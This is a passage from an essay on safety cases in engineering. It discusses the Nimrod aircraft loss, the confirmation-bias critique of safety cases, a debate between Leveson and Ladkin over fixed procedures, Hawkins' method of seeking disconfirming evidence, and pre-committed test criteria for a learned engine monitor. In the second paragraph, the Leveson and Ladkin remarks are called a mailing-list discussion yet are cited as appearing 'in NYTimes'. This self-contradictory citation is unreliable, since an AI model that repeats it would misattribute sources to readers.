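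The main example of a failed safety case is that of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Hawkins quotes the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, which called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which staff spend their time writing arguments that a system is safe instead of making it safe.

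In a mailing-list discussion, Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes*, argued for required procedures because a company following a fixed process does not choose which information to give the regulator, which leaves less room for bias. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes*, replied by asking why, if the bias is such a problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it. The question is fair, but Ladkin assumes that the bias does not affect these engineers badly.

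Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, call the risk of confirmation bias credible but reject other objections, such as the idea that developers only write safety cases after finishing the system. To counter the bias, Hawkins would have developers stop after each step of the argument and look for evidence that the claim is false, or reasons why the evidence offered doesn't support it. An independent reviewer then examines the whole case, and developers update it when the system or its use changes.

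Hawkins illustrates the method on an insulin pump but does not test whether it reduces bias. Habli and colleagues note that the effectiveness of most safety activities is still an open question, which would include the fixed procedures that Leveson prefers. Developers of a learned engine monitor also have no complete fixed procedure to follow yet, because the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard is still a draft and does not cover ground-based monitors.

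In the engine example, the best protection is to set the numbers before the evidence arrives. The developers have little room to reinterpret a bad result if they commit to 299 faults, a 350-flight deadline and a definition of a miss, and an outside team holds the test data. The assumptions are harder to protect. A developer who wants the monitor approved has an incentive to believe that the inspection and the monitor fail independently, so a reviewer who gains nothing from approval should try to disprove that assumption.
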